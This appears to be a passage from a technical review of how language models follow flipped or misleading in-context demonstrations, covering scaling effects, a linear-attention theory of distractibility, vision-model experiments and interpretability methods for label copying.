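For example, if $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the model follows the flipped rule about 2% of the time with no demonstrations, 24% with 8, 50% with 16, 84% with 32 and 98% with 64. The same model would therefore mostly keep to its prior in a test with 8 demonstrations but mostly override it in a test with 32.

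Bigelow and colleagues mostly tested personas, such as getting a model to answer questions as a narcissist would, but they also tested flipped labels on sentences from financial news, with three possible labels. The model needed substantially more demonstrations to adopt the flipped labels than to adopt a persona. The equation still predicted its behaviour well, with a correlation of 0.96 on data left out of the fit.

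In the persona tests, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 picked up the new behaviour substantially faster than smaller models, often from a few examples. If flipped labels work the same way, a larger model might need fewer demonstrations rather than have an ability that smaller models lack. The size at which the ability seems to appear would then depend on how many demonstrations the researchers used. The persona tests can't establish this for flipped labels, so someone would have to measure how performance changes with the number of demonstrations at several model sizes.

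However, more demonstrations don't necessarily remove the prior's influence. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen and colleagues (2023) filled the context windows of older open models with demonstrations, including models with 40 to 70 billion parameters. The models learned flipped labels significantly better than chance, but their performance levelled off and they remained less certain than with ordinary labels. They learned arbitrary labels more slowly than ordinary labels but faster than flipped ones.

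Conventional fine-tuning should keep improving a model's performance as long as the new examples contradict what the model learned earlier. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) compares fine-tuning with in-context demonstrations on a task where the model reads a list of steps and decides whether they lead back to the start. When "Yes" and "No" were swapped, the model did poorly with demonstrations alone and much better with fine-tuning. A model that fails to follow flipped demonstrations may therefore still be able to learn the reversed rule through fine-tuning.

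### A theory of why larger models are more sensitive

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a mathematical explanation. They start with a network that has one layer of linear attention and learns to predict a number from demonstrations. For demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$ and a question $x_q$, its prediction is

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\, x_i^{\top} U x_q,$$

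where $M$ is the number of demonstrations and $U$ is a matrix learned in training. The rank of $U$, written $r$, is the number of independent directions in the input that the network can use, and it serves as the measure of size.

Shi and colleagues proved that the best network of rank $r$ keeps only the $r$ directions along which the inputs vary most. They compare these main directions to words like "positive" and "negative", and the minor ones to words like "even" and "just". A larger network keeps more directions, which helps if the task depends on the extra ones but otherwise adds more noise.

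If the prompts in training were long, the average squared error on a new task is approximately

$$B + \frac{1}{M}\Big[(r+1)A + rB + r\sigma^2\Big].$$

Here $A$ is the strength of the part of the rule that uses directions the network covers, $B$ is the strength of the part it can't see, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of random noise in the labels. Suppose the rule uses only the first two directions, with $A = 1$ and $B = 0$, and there are 16 demonstrations:

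| Labels | Small network, $r = 2$ | Large network, $r = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Noise with variance 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 |

The noise adds 0.12 to the small network's error and 0.62 to the large one's. But if the other eight directions matter as much in total as the first two, the small network has $A = B = 1$, while the large one has $A = 2$ and $B = 0$. With 160 noisy demonstrations, the small network's error is then 1.04 and the large one's is 0.20. The theory therefore predicts that larger models are more easily distracted by noise when a simple rule is enough and there are few demonstrations, but not that they are worse in general.

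A second proof reaches a similar conclusion for a two-layer network that decides whether two hidden features agree. Size here is the number of attention heads. The larger network again covers more features, and more of the irrelevant variation in the input affects its output.

The theory is about random noise, and a complete flip isn't random. In the first network, changing the sign of every $y_i$ changes the sign of $\hat y$ whatever the rank, so even the smallest network would follow a complete flip perfectly. This is because its training tasks include each rule and its opposite equally often, so it learns no prior about what a label means. In the second network, the best solution pairs heads so that changing the sign of every label doesn't change the prediction at either size. So neither proof can explain why, when labels are flipped, a small language model's answers still follow its prior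 while a large one's reverse.

Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, using 16 demonstrations per prompt. As they flipped more labels, the larger models lost more accuracy, while the smaller ones seldom fell below chance. This held with and without instruction training. The results agree with the 2023 result, and a partial flip acts somewhat like noise. But they also fit the simpler explanation that larger models learn whatever rule the demonstrations follow.

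They looked for distraction more directly by adding irrelevant sentences to film reviews. In the last layer, attention in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 mostly linked the labels to the original review, while in the 70-billion-parameter model it linked them to both the review and the added sentence. However, attention weights are a weak guide to how text affects an answer, as the comparison of eleven models on BoolQ showed.

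### Distracting but correct demonstrations

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite of what the theory predicts. They kept every label correct and reworded the demonstration reviews, but left the test reviews ordinary. One demonstration might become "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", with the label "negative".

Replacing all 32 demonstrations with examples of this kind lowered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 96.4% to 56.9%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 98.2% to 66.0%. Larger models in the same families dropped less, and the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected. Replacing reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" lowered scores only a little, so the larger drops didn't come only from the models losing track of the task.

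Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to all eight demonstrations in a logic test of medium difficulty. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's score dropped from 72.9% to 68.1%, while the 70-billion-parameter version's score dropped only from 87.2% to 86.0%. Size didn't give a consistent advantage on simple arithmetic problems.

These distractions differ from the independent random noise in the proofs, so the experiment doesn't contradict the mathematics. But it weakens the case for using the theory to predict that larger language models are generally more distractible. A large model may respond more to consistently flipped labels and also be better at recognising which parts of a demonstration are irrelevant to the question.

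### Overriding priors in current models

The effect of size also appears in models that process images. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models edited pictures, such as a peacock with three legs, and asked how many legs were visible. Models often answered "two" because birds normally have two legs. The demonstrations were pictures of other animals with the correct counts, so following them meant relying on the picture rather than the prior.

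Across five kinds of task, 16 demonstrations raised accuracy on the unusual pictures by 27.2 points in the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and by 15.1 points in the 32-billion-parameter version. Accuracy on normal pictures hardly changed. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions gained less, and shuffling the labels in their demonstrations made little difference, which suggests that they mostly learned the format. This is good evidence for a size effect within one recent family, although the models' prior knowledge here concerns facts about animals and objects rather than the meanings of labels.

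*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in a test with false scientific rules. The demonstrations in its 3,500 prompts consistently applied a false rule. The wording presented the rule as, for example, somebody's personal theory, and the question asked for the real answer, so following the demonstrations was a mistake. The score is the share of real answers among those that matched either the real or the false rule.

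Qwen3's 0.6-billion-parameter base model gave the real answer 27.58% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter one 24.12%. The larger model followed the false rule slightly more often, but even the smallest followed it almost three quarters of the time. Removing both the demonstrations and the statement of the rule raised the share of real answers by an average of 43.8 percentage points, so the models could often give the real answer. Demonstrations can evidently override what small models learned in training. Applying a false rule to a new case may be easier than using "negative" to mean "positive", because the words in a false rule keep their usual meanings.

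Among current commercial and large open models, the scores ranged from 13.56% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 55.08% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Kimi K3 at 44.78%. These models differ in training as well as size, and the range is far wider than the 3.5 points across the Qwen3 models. Li and colleagues also found that symbol tuning and a similar method could make models follow false rules more often. Training a model to follow demonstrations despite its prior can therefore do harm when the prior is right.

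Small models that aren't transformers can also adapt to flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that three models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters improved at the flipped version of some tasks when given more demonstrations, although transformers improved most. This makes a fixed size threshold for adapting to flipped labels less likely, although a model can do better than it does with no demonstrations and still not follow them most of the time.

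### Copying a label and learning a rule

A model can give the flipped label without having learned a flipped rule. In *In-Context Fixation*, Ming Liu (2026) gave six base models (0.8 to 8 billion parameters) eight demonstrations that all had the same label. After eight examples labelled "cat", the models almost never labelled a description of a dog "dog". Accuracy was at most 12%, far below chance, but the models had only copied the repeated word. A flipped-label test therefore needs balanced labels, as in the 2023 study, for accuracy below 50% to count as evidence of a learned rule.

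The models also copied meaningless labels. When every label was "foo", they gave "foo" a probability above 92%. When the labels varied among "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", those five words together got 42% to 67%, and "dog", which wasn't a label, got less than 0.2%. Small models can therefore learn from the labels in demonstrations which words are acceptable answers, without learning which answer belongs to which input. To reverse "positive" and "negative", they need to learn that pairing too.

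### Looking for a mechanism the small model doesn't use

Suppose a large model favours "positive" by 2 nats after ordinary demonstrations and "negative" by 2 nats after flipped ones. Patching activations from one prompt into the other can show which components account for this 4-nat change. If a small model's preference for "positive" falls only from 2 nats to 1.9, there is only a 0.1-nat change to explain. The small model's circuit may show in detail how a model answers from its semantic prior, but it can't show how the large model overrides that prior, because the small model doesn't override it. Function-vector heads found in the small model might likewise carry the ordinary sentiment task but not the reversal.

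The small model may still contain part of the mechanism. Some heads could read the flipped labels while others cancel their effect, as with the writers and cancellers in Pythia.

Finding a condition in which the small model does follow the demonstrations helps, but each option changes the problem. More demonstrations make the prompt longer and may bring in other mechanisms. Arbitrary labels remove the conflict with the prior, so the circuit needs no part that resolves it. Symbol tuning could create a mechanism that ordinary training would not. Log-odds are better than accuracy for choosing a condition because they measure how far the demonstrations shifted the model's prediction, even if its answer stayed the same.

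Once a small model has the behaviour, experiments can examine how its layers contribute to it, as Ming Liu's copying experiments did. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, replacing the attention outputs of just three layers with those from a prompt with correct labels raised the average probability of "dog" from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the 44.3% that the correct prompt itself produced. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, applying the final readout to the middle layers gave the correct answer almost every time, but later layers replaced it with the repeated label.

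A large model that follows flipped labels might also work out the true sentiment in its middle layers and then reverse it. Researchers could test this by reading the sentiment at each layer and patching the layers where the answer changes. The small model makes this a reasonable hypothesis to test first, but swapping two labels is more complex than copying one, so the large model may well do it differently.
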